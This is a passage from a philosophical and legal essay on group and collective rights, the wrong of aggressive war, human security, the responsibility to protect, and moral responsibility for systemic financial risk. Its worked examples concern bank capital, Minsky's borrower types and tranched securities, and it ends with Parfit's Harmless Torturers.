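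The narrow definition of genocide excludes most of the deaths in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Well over a million people died between 1975 and 1979, many of them from hunger and forced labour, and most were Khmer, like their rulers. In 2018 a UN-backed court convicted two surviving leaders of genocide, but only for their treatment of the Vietnamese minority and, in one leader's case, the Muslim Cham. The other deaths fitted Lauterpacht's concept of crimes against humanity.

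Lemkin's concept of genocide adds more to protections for individuals in a case like Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in 1995. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal reasoned that a community of about 40,000 could not survive there after losing so many of its men. The loss they described harmed the women who survived as well as the men who were killed. That harm can be explained without assuming that the group has feelings or matters apart from its members, so the case doesn't settle what kind of entity could hold a group's rights.

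### Rights that people hold together

*Group Rights*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two ways to understand a right held by a group. In the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single party, like a football club that remains the same club when its players change. In the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and the group has no moral standing apart from theirs.

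Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of the collective kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He set three conditions:

1. Some interest of human beings justifies placing a duty on someone.
2. People have that interest as members of a group, and it is an interest in a public good, meaning one that is open to all of them and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others.
3. No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

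The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways can't oblige the city to build a network of them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may.

A stable economy seems to fit these conditions well. Suppose a rule that makes banks safer costs borrowers €600 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a banking crisis from 4% to 2%. If a crisis costs each of ten million households €5,000 on average, the rule is worth €100 a year to each household and €1 billion a year in total. No single household could demand that borrowers pay €600 million for the sake of its own €100, but the ten million households together might have a right to the rule.

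Peace only partly meets Raz's third condition. One woman's interest in staying alive is enough to make it wrong to bomb her, so protection from bombing fails the condition and needs no collective right. But keeping the peace also takes diplomats, ceasefire monitors and sometimes thousands of peacekeepers. One villager's interest in peace can't oblige foreign governments to provide all this, though the interests of a million villagers might. On Raz's account, then, a collective right to peace is mostly a right to have others help maintain it.

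Critics object that Raz's account reintroduces aggregation. If the banking rule were worth only €50 to each household, the total would be €500 million and the right would presumably disappear. Rights are supposed to protect people from this kind of adding up. The danger is greatest for outsiders. If the cheapest way to secure everyone's €100 were to ruin a thousand families in a neighbouring country, the total gain might still justify it. Raz's account probably needs a limit like Voorhoeve's, so that small gains to savers can't be weighed against a family's ruin.

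Denise Réaume reserves group rights for goods that people can enjoy only together, such as a shared language. Clean air is a public good, but each person can enjoy it individually, so she thinks a factory that poisons the air can violate each resident's own right. Applied to war, her distinction suggests that shelling a town violates each resident's rights, while conquering it may also violate a right to self-government that the residents hold together.

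### What the UN has declared

Governments have endorsed some of these rights on paper. In 1984 the UN General Assembly declared that the peoples of the planet have a "sacred right to peace", with 34 states abstaining. In 2016 it assigned the right to individuals instead, declaring that everyone has the right to enjoy peace. That declaration passed by 131 votes to 34, with 19 abstentions. The Declaration on the Right to Development (1986) entitles "every human person and all peoples" to take part in development and enjoy its benefits. The United States cast the only vote against it.

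None of these declarations is a treaty, so a country that breaks one doesn't thereby break the law. In 2023 the Human Rights Council sent the General Assembly a draft treaty on development, but it would bind only the states that ratified it. Peoples already have some rights in binding law under the two main human rights covenants of 1966, which give all peoples a right of self-determination and forbid anyone to deprive a people of its means of subsistence.

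The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) goes further and gives peoples binding rights to peace and development. In 2003 the commission that monitors it found that Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had violated these rights, among others, when they occupied parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The commission recommended reparations but could not order them. It also found violations of individual rights, including the right to life, and based many of its findings of both kinds on the same killings and looting. The group rights helped to describe the occupation as a whole, but they gave the commission no more power to end it.

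### Whom does aggressive war wrong?

In the usual legal view, the victim of aggressive war is a state. The Rome Statute defines an act of aggression as armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. Walzer defends this view with what he calls the domestic analogy, the idea that states have rights more or less as individuals do. Jeff McMahan, who rejects the analogy, says it implies that losing sovereignty is like death for a state and losing territory is like an amputation. Walzer thinks states matter because of the communities they protect, so his view is also about peoples.

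The lawyer Tom Dannenbaum, in *Why Have We Criminalized Aggressive War?* (2017), agrees that a breach between states usually decides whether a war is criminal. But he thinks the war is a crime because it kills people without justification. One of his arguments is that states once went to war to enforce their sovereign rights, for example to recover lost land, and the ban on aggression took this power away, which would be strange if the ban's main purpose were to protect sovereignty. He also points out that secretly manipulating another country's elections can do great damage to its independence without killing anyone, and that this is illegal but not an international crime.

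Dannenbaum compares the difference to that between an armed mugger and a pickpocket who takes the same wallet. The comparison seems to support a mixed view, because the mugger's threat explains why his crime is worse, but he has also stolen a wallet. Similarly, an invader can wrong people both by killing them and by taking their country.

The two views differ most over soldiers. Suppose an invasion kills 15,000 soldiers and 5,000 civilians on the defending side. On the traditional view, the crime of aggression has one victim, the state, and soldiers on both sides may kill each other as long as they obey the laws of war. Walzer holds that ordinary soldiers aren't responsible for their leaders' decision to fight. On Dannenbaum's view, the invasion wrongs all 20,000 of the dead. After Iraq invaded Kuwait and Eritrea invaded Ethiopia, the commissions that awarded compensation left out soldiers'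 deaths. Dannenbaum thinks the International Criminal Court should count them.

The law already protects soldiers who refuse to commit war crimes. He thinks it should also protect those who refuse to join an aggressive war, and grant them refugee status if their own country punishes them. But he would not prosecute the soldiers who do fight. Few of them know that the war is illegal, and an invading soldier who faced punishment just for taking part would have less reason to spare prisoners. *Crime of Aggression, Humanity, and the Soldier* (2019), a review of his later book on the subject in *The American Journal of International Law*, describes soldiers as both potential victims and potential perpetrators.

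The two accounts also disagree about bloodless invasions, but in the opposite direction. Germany took Austria in 1938 and Bohemia and Moravia in 1939 almost without fighting. If the crime lay in destroying a state's independence, these invasions would be perfect examples, since they succeeded completely. But the main Nuremberg tribunal distinguished them from aggressive wars. Later American tribunals did count them as criminal, under a law that covered invasions as well as wars, and stressed Germany's threats of violence. Göring had told the Czech president that he would destroy Prague from the air.

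Dannenbaum concludes that bloodless invasions are serious breaches of international law but probably not crimes. He says the same of Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, which caused no significant casualties. Awkwardly, this means an invader can escape criminal liability because the victims decide not to resist. He answers that we often judge people by what they did rather than what they would have done, so someone who threatens to kill is less guilty than someone who kills. This is a reasonable answer about punishment, but it doesn't fully explain what was wrong with annexing Bohemia. The Czechs lost the power to govern themselves, which none of them had held alone, and a right they held jointly explains this loss better than the threat of deaths does.

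### Aggression and the right to life

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, has come close to Dannenbaum's view. In its General Comment 36, adopted in 2018, the committee says that a state engaged in aggression that costs lives automatically violates the right to life. It also says that killing in accordance with the laws of war is generally not arbitrary. So when an invading soldier kills an armed defender in battle, the soldier's government violates the defender's right to life, even if the soldier obeyed every rule that applies to him.

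Just Security's *Aggression, Armed Conflict, and the Right to Life* explains the reasoning with reference to a draft of the comment. A killing is normally arbitrary if it has no legal basis or breaks laws that protect life. By definition, aggression is neither self-defence nor authorised by the Security Council, and it breaks the general ban on armed force. The deaths it causes are therefore arbitrary. The committee's statement does not cover an invasion in which nobody dies, though such an invasion may violate other rights.

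The UN Human Rights Committee also calls efforts to avert war "among the most important safeguards for the right to life", and says that states may breach that right if they don't take all reasonable measures to settle disputes peacefully. So an individual right can support much of what people want from a right to peace. The committee's comments guide how states and courts read the covenant, but they aren't binding.

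Lawyers are now testing this reading. In July 2024 three organisations complained to the committee on behalf of 18 victims of a Russian missile attack that killed 29 people and injured more than 200 in the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia, according to Legal Action Worldwide's *NGOs file landmark complaint to UN Human Rights Committee on Russian aggression* (2024). Three of the dead were air force officers. The organisations claim the right to life for them as well as for the civilians, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*. The same organisations have since used the argument in a second complaint, about people who died when the Kakhovka dam was destroyed, according to SITU's *Side event to the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council*.

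The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread violations in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, explains that the court had earlier treated active fighting as too chaotic for a state to have control over the people it attacks. This time it found that planned, large-scale attacks did give Russia authority over their victims, although Britain and France had argued for a narrower rule. But the court didn't decide whether the war itself was legal, which neither Ukraine nor the Netherlands had asked it to do. Khachatryan approves, arguing that an unlawful war doesn't automatically violate human rights, but under the committee's general comment it does if anyone is killed.

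### Human security

Other reformers have tried to change what governments mean by security. In its *Human Development Report* of 1994, the UN Development Programme argued that security had too long meant protecting borders, while most people worried more about jobs, food, disease and crime. It proposed "human security", which means safety from lasting threats such as hunger and from sudden disruptions of daily life. The report divided this into seven kinds, including economic, food, community and political security. It called on governments to spend less on arms and more on preventing these harms.

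The idea became more prominent after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13% in a year. Japan's prime minister, Keizo Obuchi, adopted it, and in 1999 Japan paid for a UN trust fund that supports local projects on health, poverty and recovery from war. Such projects can help families after a collapse, but they don't stop banks from failing. Asian finance ministers addressed that problem more directly in 2000 by agreeing to lend one another foreign currency in a crisis.

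Human security has achieved more where it led to a precise rule. Canada and Norway promoted it in their campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and the treaty's members have since destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But in 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they would leave the treaty. They returned to the older idea of security as the defence of territory, judging that they might need mines to protect their borders.

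States promised little in General Assembly Resolution 66/290, which they agreed in 2012. They recognized that people have a right to live in freedom and dignity, "free from poverty and despair", but added that human security creates no new legal obligations and doesn't involve the use of force. A family that loses everything in an economic crash can cite the resolution when asking for help, but can't use it to demand help.

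### The responsibility to protect

The responsibility to protect does allow force, but against fewer harms. An international commission proposed it in 2001, after the UN had failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and governments endorsed a version at the UN World Summit in 2005. Each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should help it do so. If a state is "manifestly failing" to protect its population and peaceful means are inadequate, other states are prepared to act through the Security Council, case by case.

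The responsibility to protect covers famine only when it results from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. In 2008, Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar, and the ruling generals held up foreign aid. France's foreign minister suggested invoking the responsibility to protect. Other governments replied that it didn't cover natural disasters, and Myanmar's neighbours eventually negotiated access for relief workers.

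Supporters of the responsibility to protect often cite Kenya as a success. A disputed election in December 2007 set off violence that killed more than a thousand people, and Kofi Annan then mediated an agreement to share power. The doctrine may have encouraged governments to back him, but diplomats had mediated in such conflicts long before it existed.

Libya was the main test of using force to protect civilians. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised such force, and air strikes halted government troops outside Benghazi. NATO continued its campaign until rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and Libya later fell into civil war. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the threat to civilians had been overstated and that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change. Russia and China vetoed much milder resolutions on Syria, where the UN's human rights office estimates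 that more than 306,000 civilians died in the first ten years of war.

States that agree about a responsibility can still disagree about who should carry it out, as with the duty to feed people in Darfur. They can also abuse the responsibility. Dannenbaum thinks the best reason for banning intervention without the Security Council's approval is the fear that governments would use humanitarian pretexts for other wars. But he wouldn't treat a genuine rescue as the crime of aggression, because it uses force to stop killing, even though it infringes a state's sovereignty.

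### Who speaks for a group, and what it may ask of its members

A people needs someone to say on its behalf whether it has a complaint, which an individual can usually do for herself. After Russian troops took over Crimea in 2014, the authorities there held a hurried referendum in which voters reportedly chose to join Russia. The Russian government treated the result as the will of the Crimean people. Even a free vote would not have settled whether the right to hold it belonged to the residents of Crimea, to all Ukrainians, or to the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported in 1944 and whose leaders called for a boycott.

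The same problem arises inside smaller groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that giving rights to a minority often strengthens its conservative leaders against its women and dissenters, who can't easily leave. The philosopher Will Kymlicka therefore favours group rights that restrain outsiders and is reluctant to accept those that restrict members. *Group rights and shared interests* notes that this approach has become popular because it appears to rule out conflict between the group and its members. It can't rule out all such conflict, since somebody still has to decide when to use the group's right against outsiders and when to bargain it away.

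War makes that conflict severe. Suppose an invader will annex a province without hurting anyone if nobody resists, but defending it will kill 20,000 conscripts. Walzer thinks that a community's independence is worth dying for. The legal scholar Dwight Newman holds that a group may make demands on its members only if those demands serve the members' own interests, including their interests as members. Citizens have an interest in governing themselves, but the conscripts who die will not share in the self-government they save, and it is hard to justify their orders to them by the benefits to everyone else.

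One defense of conscription is that the invader created the choice. The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that people facing a lethal threat have no duty to surrender their political rights to save their lives. This explains why volunteers may fight, but not why a government may force others to join them. A right that citizens hold jointly is a poor basis for sending some of them to die unless the alternative also threatens individuals with something comparably serious. In 2014 Ukraine chose not to fight for Crimea, and several governments praised its restraint. That praise would be harder to understand if losing territory were to a state what losing a limb is to a person.

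### Whether anyone can wrong humanity

Humanity is the largest group that anyone has proposed to protect, and it lacks most of what philosophers look for in a holder of corporate rights. Peter French distinguishes a mere collection, such as a crowd at a bus stop, from an organisation with rules and a way of making decisions. Humanity has no such way of making decisions, though the law can supply one for a limited purpose. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) vests the minerals of the deep seabed in "mankind as a whole" and appoints an international authority to act on its behalf. But this shows only that a treaty can make humanity an owner, as a statute can create a company.

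In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Hannah Arendt suggested another way to wrong humanity. She described genocide as an attack on human diversity, and so as a crime against humankind committed on the body of the Jewish people. This helps explain why people far away may judge the perpetrators. But if diversity matters because of what it contributes to people's lives, destroying it wrongs those people, and we don't need to count humanity as a further victim.

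Extinction is the hardest case for this reply. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the second war kills 80 million more than the first. If we count only the victims' complaints, the second war is about 1% worse, because the people who would have lived after it will never exist and so can't complain. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was far greater than the gap between peace and the first war, because the second war would also end human history.

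Someone who believes in corporate rights can say that the second war wrongs humanity itself. Parfit didn't need this claim, because he thought an outcome could be worse without being worse for anyone. An answer closer to Raz draws on Samuel Scheffler, who argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people care about, from cancer research to a family business, would lose its point if they knew nobody would come after them. Everyone alive therefore has an interest in humanity's survival, and together they could have a right to it. That right would protect humanity only as long as living people wanted it to continue. If a last generation freely agreed to have no children, none of them could complain, but a right held by humanity itself would still count against their decision.

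## Placing duties on institutions and making the system safe

A right to a stable economy does little unless someone is responsible for keeping it stable. Institutionalists therefore start with duties, asking who can prevent a collapse and how the system would have to work for them to succeed. Banking is a good test of this approach because a crash can ruin people who never dealt with a failed bank, and many of those who help cause it break no law.

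### O'Neill's case for starting with duties

Onora O'Neill's objection to the right to food, that nobody in particular has to provide it, comes from a more general argument:

1. A person has a claim-right only if somebody has the matching duty.
2. If the right is to be left alone, everyone has the duty, and everyone can carry it out at once. A woman can refrain from robbing eight billion people without any planning.
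3. If the right is to receive something, such as food or medical care, nobody can provide it for everyone. People have to divide the work.
4. Until they do, someone who goes without can't tell who has wronged her, or whether anyone has.
5. So people who want to secure such a right should first settle who must do what, and check that those agents are able to do it.

The last step is easy to neglect. In *Global justice*, O'Neill (2004) criticises people who assume that states or "the international community" can secure rights even when those institutions lack the power to do so. In an Irish Times interview, *When it comes to human rights, we want duty-free*, she said that globalisation has weakened even the European states that have tried hardest to meet human rights standards.

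In October 2008 Iceland's three largest banks, whose assets were roughly ten times the country's yearly output, failed within days of each other. Iceland's deposit guarantee fund covered several hundred thousand British and Dutch savers, but it held only a tiny fraction of what it owed them. The savers had a right, and a named institution had the matching duty but couldn't pay. The British and Dutch governments paid most of the savers instead.

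Defenders of rights reply to O'Neill that a right can exist before the institution that protects it, and can be the reason for creating that institution. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and many savers lost their money. Congress then set up a federal insurer, and from 1934 a saver whose bank failed could claim up to $2,500 from it. On O'Neill's view, a saver in 1932 had no right to such a payment, since nobody had a duty to make it. A defender can agree but say that her interest in keeping her savings already gave Congress a duty to organise some protection, and that Congress would have wronged her by doing nothing.

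This reply seems good, though the right it preserves is fairly weak. The saver in 1932 could demand that legislators take steps towards insurance, but she couldn't demand her savings back. O'Neill can also explain why Congress should have acted, because she thinks we have duties not to be indifferent to people in need even when no particular person can claim our help. Both sides agree that savers need an insurer, but they disagree about what justifies it.

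### Harm that people cause within the rules

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is about harm that people produce together while following accepted rules. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She can't afford anything near her job, so she spends her savings on a car and looks further out. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has. She and her children may soon be homeless, although everyone she dealt with behaved normally and some of them tried to help.

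Young calls this structural injustice, which occurs when ordinary social processes put a large group of people at risk of deprivation or domination while giving others more opportunities. Sandy may have no complaint against her landlord, but she and everyone in her position can object to a housing market that makes it so easy to become homeless.

The crash of 2008 also began with housing. Linarelli, in *Luck, Justice and Systemic Financial Risk*, calls it a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone from first-time buyers to Wall Street traders did what suited them and the combined result was a catastrophe. He distinguishes two risks in buying a house. The buyer takes on market risk herself, because her house may lose value. Her mortgage also adds slightly to systemic risk, which falls on other people. Linarelli thinks this requires an institutional response, since no single participant could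 do much to reduce systemic risk by holding back. (Whether one bank's contribution is wrong is a separate question.)

Many of the people who suffered in the financial crisis had hardly contributed to it. Schuppert, in *Zur Auferlegung systemischer Finanzrisiken* ("On imposing systemic financial risks"), notes that large investors lost fortunes, but those whose whole livelihood was threatened were mostly small firms and people on low incomes. He objects to asking whether they could have insured themselves, because that comes close to blaming a pensioner for not knowing that his pension fund had bought overrated derivatives.

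Young separates responsibility for structural injustice from guilt. A person is guilty because of something she did, and courts are a good place to establish that. But *The Moral Mathematics and Responsibilities of Financial Crises* reports that only one banker went to jail in the United States after the crash, and adds that prosecuting individuals doesn't prevent economic collapse. Young thinks everyone who takes part in an unjust structure has a responsibility to work with others to change it. A person's share depends on how much power she has over the structure, how much she gains from it, how much she needs it to change, and how easily she can organise with others.

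Young wanted to avoid blame because it makes people defensive. Martha Nussbaum objects in the book's foreword that this lets people off too easily. She argues that if people ignore a responsibility this year, we can blame them for it next year. Nussbaum seems right, especially about officials. A regulator who could make banks safer and does nothing for five years deserves more blame than a first-time home buyer.

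### How good years lead to a crisis

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that a long period of stability makes a financial system fragile. He sorted borrowers into three kinds, according to whether their income covers their debts. Suppose three landlords own identical buildings, and each collects €60,000 a year in rent after expenses:

| Minsky's name | Debt | Yearly payment at 5% interest | Yearly payment at 7% interest |
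|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | €500,000 | €50,000 | €60,000 |
| Speculative | €900,000 | €45,000 | €63,000 |
| Ponzi | €1,400,000 | €70,000 | €98,000 |

The hedge borrower pays the interest and €25,000 of the debt each year. The speculative borrower pays only the interest, so he needs a new loan when the old one falls due. The Ponzi borrower can't cover the interest. He bought when prices were high, and he expects to borrow more against the building as its price rises.

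After a crisis, lenders insist on hedge finance. After several years with few defaults, cautious lenders lose customers to bolder ones, whose loans are also being repaid. The extra lending drives up property prices, which makes the bold loans look safe. Eventually interest rates rise or prices stop rising. At 7%, the hedge borrower can just pay, but the speculative borrower is now short of cash every year, like the Ponzi borrower. The speculative and Ponzi borrowers may both have to sell, and their sales lower the price of every similar building. Lenders then refuse to renew loans to people who could have paid.

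*Systemic Financial Risks and How to Cope With Them* similarly describes 1995 to 2007 as a period when apparent stability encouraged financial firms to take more and more risk. In *Introduction*, Dempsey and Sorell recount how American house prices fell after 2006 and then collapsed, and how the defaults, runs and cash shortages that followed spread from Wall Street to Europe and beyond.

Statistical evidence also supports Minsky. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor (2012) studied 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that rapid growth in lending predicted financial crises. Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer (2018) found in data from 60 countries that long periods of unusually calm stock markets tended to precede banking crises. These are correlations, and supervisors can't use them to predict the year of a crisis, but they are a good reason not to treat a quiet decade as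 evidence of safety.

### When every bank obeys its own safety rule

Suppose ten banks each own bonds worth €100 million, funded by €90 million of borrowed money and €10 million of capital. The law requires capital of at least 10% of assets. Then bond prices fall by 1%.

Each bank now has assets of €99 million and capital of €9 million, a ratio of 9.1%. The simplest way to get back to 10% is to sell €9 million of bonds and repay debt with the money, leaving €9 million of capital against €90 million of assets. This would work if only one bank did it, but all ten sell at once, and their sales push the price down by a further 2%. Each bank loses another €1.98 million, which leaves it with capital of €7.02 million and assets of €88.2 million, a ratio of 8%.

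Every bank has followed the rule and is less safe than if none had sold. To reach a ratio of 10% now, each would have to sell another €18 million of bonds. If selling twice as much lowers the price twice as far, by 4%, the ratio falls to about 5%.

A supervisor who checks banks one at a time would tell each of the ten banks below the minimum to restore its ratio, while one responsible for the whole system would ask what happens if they all obey. She could order each bank to raise €900,000 from new shareholders, which would restore the ratio without selling assets. Better still, she could have required 12% in good years and allowed 10% in bad ones. Each bank would then have had €11 million of capital against €99 million of assets, or 11.1%, after the first fall in prices, and none would have needed to sell.

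Economists call this kind of danger endogenous risk, because it comes from the way people in the market react to one another. Members of the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics warned of this type of risk in 2001, in a response to proposed international banking rules, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2024). When Queen Elizabeth visited the school in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed the crisis approaching.

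Aligning managers' pay with shareholders' interests doesn't solve the problem either. The Global Solutions Initiative points out that a risk can be good for a large bank's investors and bad for the public. Suppose a deal has a 95% chance of earning investors €10 million and a 5% chance of losing them €100 million. On average, they gain €4.5 million. If the loss would also bring down other firms and cost the public €400 million, the public loses €20 million on average. Well-informed shareholders would still vote for the deal because they gain from it on average.

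### Do the system-wide tools work?

Since 2008 many countries have adopted tools for supervising the financial system. Banks build up extra capital in good years, which regulators can release in bad ones. The largest banks must hold more capital than small ones, because their failure would do more damage. Regulators also limit how much home buyers can borrow relative to their income or the price of the house, and run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a severe recession.

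The American stress test of 2009 avoided the problem in the bond example. Regulators examined 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital, a fixed amount that they couldn't reduce by selling assets. The banks raised most of it from private investors within months, and confidence in them recovered, although the government had also promised to supply any capital they couldn't raise.

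From 2000, Spain required its banks to set aside extra reserves in good years. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues (2017) compared firms that borrowed from different banks and found that, once the crisis began, firms whose banks had larger reserves kept more of their credit and workers. But the reserves were far too small to cover the losses when Spain's property boom collapsed, and in 2012 the government had to borrow about €41 billion from its European partners to rescue banks.

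Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven (2017) studied 119 countries from 2000 to 2013 and found that lending, especially to households, grew more slowly where governments used more of these tools. The effect was weaker in richer and more open economies, probably because borrowers there can borrow elsewhere. In Britain, Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek (2014) found that when regulators raised capital requirements for the banks they supervised, branches of foreign banks replaced about a third of the lost lending.

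There is good evidence that the tools restrain lending and some evidence that they soften a crash. It is much less certain whether they prevent crises, because crises are rare and most of the tools are new. Risk can also move outside the banks. In March 2020, hedge funds and other investors sold so many US government bonds that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, bought more than $1 trillion of them within weeks. Castellano argues in *Don't Call It a Failure* that financial regulation is still poorly equipped for the way shocks spread through complex systems.

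Even an excellent supervisor wouldn't aim for perfect safety. The economist Charles Goodhart told the Systemic Risk Centre, "If you try to reduce the risk to zero, there will be no activity." For example, if all ten banks had to fund their bonds entirely with their own capital, no fall in prices could bankrupt them, but they might lend much less.

### James on the wrong of living under a risk

The philosopher Aaron James thinks systemic risk raises moral problems that ordinary risk doesn't. In *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2015), he tries to explain how imposing such a risk can be unjust even if a crash never comes, and even if nobody in particular is to blame.

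The legal scholar Gregory Keating defends the first idea in a review for JOTWELL, a website where lawyers recommend new scholarship. A pedestrian who is nearly hit by a driver running a red light is frightened and angry, but she soon recovers, and the law usually gives her nothing. But someone who lives among factories that constantly release carcinogens has to live with the danger for years, often because she can't afford to move, and others seem to treat her life as worth less than theirs. James makes a similar argument about people whose livelihoods depend on financial risks that mainly benefit others.

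James's solution is a principle he calls Collective Due Care. Society must take reasonably available precautions to ensure that, for everyone who bears a systemic risk, the expected benefits exceed the expected losses. Suppose that for every investor who gains €5,000 a year from risky banking, nine workers each gain €100 from cheaper loans. Each worker also faces a 2% yearly chance of a crash that would cost her €20,000, an expected loss of €400. Together the ten people gain an average of €2,300 a year, so the system passes a cost-benefit test, but it fails James's test because each worker loses an average of €300. If stricter rules could cut the chance of a crash below 0.5% at a reasonable cost, society would owe the workers those rules.

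*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017) accepts the principle only for irreversible risks in societies that are not fully fair. When losses are reversible, compensation can correct the unfairness. In the example, the investor could pay each worker €300 a year and still be better off. The article also argues that if the workers' wages are unjustly low to begin with, a system that leaves them slightly better off may pass James's test and still be unfair. James has also applied the principle to unemployment and falling wages caused by trade. Barry (2020) criticises this in *The regulation of harm in international trade*.

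The point about compensation is only partly convincing. Money can replace lost savings, but it is harder to make up for the loss of a business that took thirty years to build. A promise of compensation after a crash also depends on somebody still having the money, which Iceland's deposit fund did not. Collective Due Care is also harder to apply than the example suggests, because nobody knows whether the chance of a crash is 2% or 0.5%. Schuppert makes this objection to cost-benefit analysis, but it applies to James too, since he also has to compare expected gains and losses.

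### The problem of tranched securities

Contractualists who judge each transaction separately may end up permitting a crash. The securities behind the 2008 crisis are an example. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and divides the repayments into slices, or tranches. The owners of the junior tranche take the first losses, and the owners of the senior tranche lose money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

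If the defaults are independent, the chance that the senior tranche loses money is about 1 in 50 million. If instead there is a 2% chance of a housing crash in which 40% of borrowers default, and about 4.3% default otherwise, each mortgage still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the senior tranche has about a 2% chance of losing money. The senior tranches of every similar pool would lose money at the same time. Tranching protects their owners from everyday defaults but leaves them exposed to a crash.

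Suppose banks make 10,000 such deals, which together raise the yearly chance of a crash by one percentage point. On average, each deal adds a one-in-a-million chance. A worker who would lose €20,000 in a crash has an expected loss of two cents from any one deal, while the deal may help a hundred families to buy homes. Her complaint is far too weak to rule out the deal. The same is true of all the other deals, so contractualists would permit every one, although together they cost her €200 a year in expected losses.

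A contractualist can answer that Scanlon's test applies to principles, not single acts. The worker can object to a principle that lets every bank make as many of these deals as it likes, and her complaint is then worth €200 a year. If a limit on the total would cost each other person less than that, she can reasonably reject unlimited dealing. This answer seems right, but a bank can't follow such a principle alone, because it doesn't know how many deals the others are making. Contractualists therefore need a regulator to count the deals and set the limit, and they can use their theory to explain why the worker is owed one.

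The answer allows some dangerous systems. If cheap credit were worth €300 a year to each person and the risk cost each of them €200 a year, nobody would have an ex ante complaint about the system, even if it occasionally ruined them all.

### Neglected duties, mistaken regulators and people left out

When an institution owes a duty only to the public in general, no individual can enforce it. Peter Paul and two other Germans lost their savings when a small bank failed in 1997. The bank did not belong to a deposit guarantee scheme, because Germany was late in carrying out a European law that required one. A German court awarded each of them the equivalent of about €20,000, the amount a scheme would have covered. They also sued for the rest of their losses, arguing that officials had supervised the bank badly. But under German law supervisors acted only in the public interest, and in 2004 the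 European Court of Justice held that European law gave depositors no right to good supervision. One reason for this rule is that supervisors who feared lawsuits might close sound banks. But it means that someone other than depositors has to notice when supervisors neglect their work.

Regulators can also come to serve the industry. The economist Anat Admati contrasts banking with aviation, where everyone involved has a reason to care about safety. Bradley (2016), in *An Unsafe Financial System*, quotes her as writing that banks "effectively compete to endanger". In an abstract reproduced in Just Money's *Current Scholarship*, the sociologist Onur Özgöde argues that the Federal Reserve rescues banks because it has been captured by the idea of systemic risk, not by financial interests. In his account, its officials learned to see every large bank failure as a threat to the whole economy. If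 he is right, supervising the system could make rescues more likely, and bankers who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful.

Honest regulators make mistakes too. In the 1980s they welcomed the pooling and selling of loans as a way to spread risk and make finance more resilient, but *Eastern Medicine for Western Finance* describes how the practice encouraged bad lending and created new systemic risks. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had known about some of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully enough. The government protected all of the bank's depositors, including a company with $3.3 billion there, although the normal insurance limit was $250,000.

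A well-run system can still leave some people worse off. In 2015 Ireland's central bank limited the size of mortgages relative to income and house prices. Viral Acharya and colleagues (2022) found that banks then shifted lending from poorer to richer borrowers and from cities to the countryside, which slowed house price growth where it had been fastest. The policy probably made another crash less likely, but it left some people unable to buy a home.

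The rescue after 2008 was also uneven. The US government put about $205 billion of capital into more than 700 banks and recovered it with a profit. It also announced a programme to lower mortgage payments for three to four million homeowners so they could keep their homes, but fewer than two million received a lasting reduction. Schuppert thinks much of the social harm of the crisis came from governments' response to it, above all from Europe's austerity policies, which Greek workers and pensioners later challenged in court.

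## When no single act makes a noticeable difference

A pensioner who loses her savings in a crash may have a strong complaint against the banks as a whole but be unable to name one that wronged her, because no single loan made her noticeably worse off. The same is true of a family that can't afford rice after thousands of traders each hold back a few sacks. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, observes that what everyone does together matters a great deal in such cases, yet one person's choice seems neither to change the outcome nor to violate anyone's rights. If so, individual rights don't protect against many of the acts that lead to famines and crashes. Philosophers have mostly debated this problem using an example about torture.

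### Parfit's Harmless Torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, begins with a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but a thousand turns leave him in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but each torturer can truthfully say that no victim would have noticed if he had not pressed his button.

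Parfit thinks the torturers act just as wrongly as they used to, and he offers two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, and in total causes as much suffering as he once inflicted on one person.

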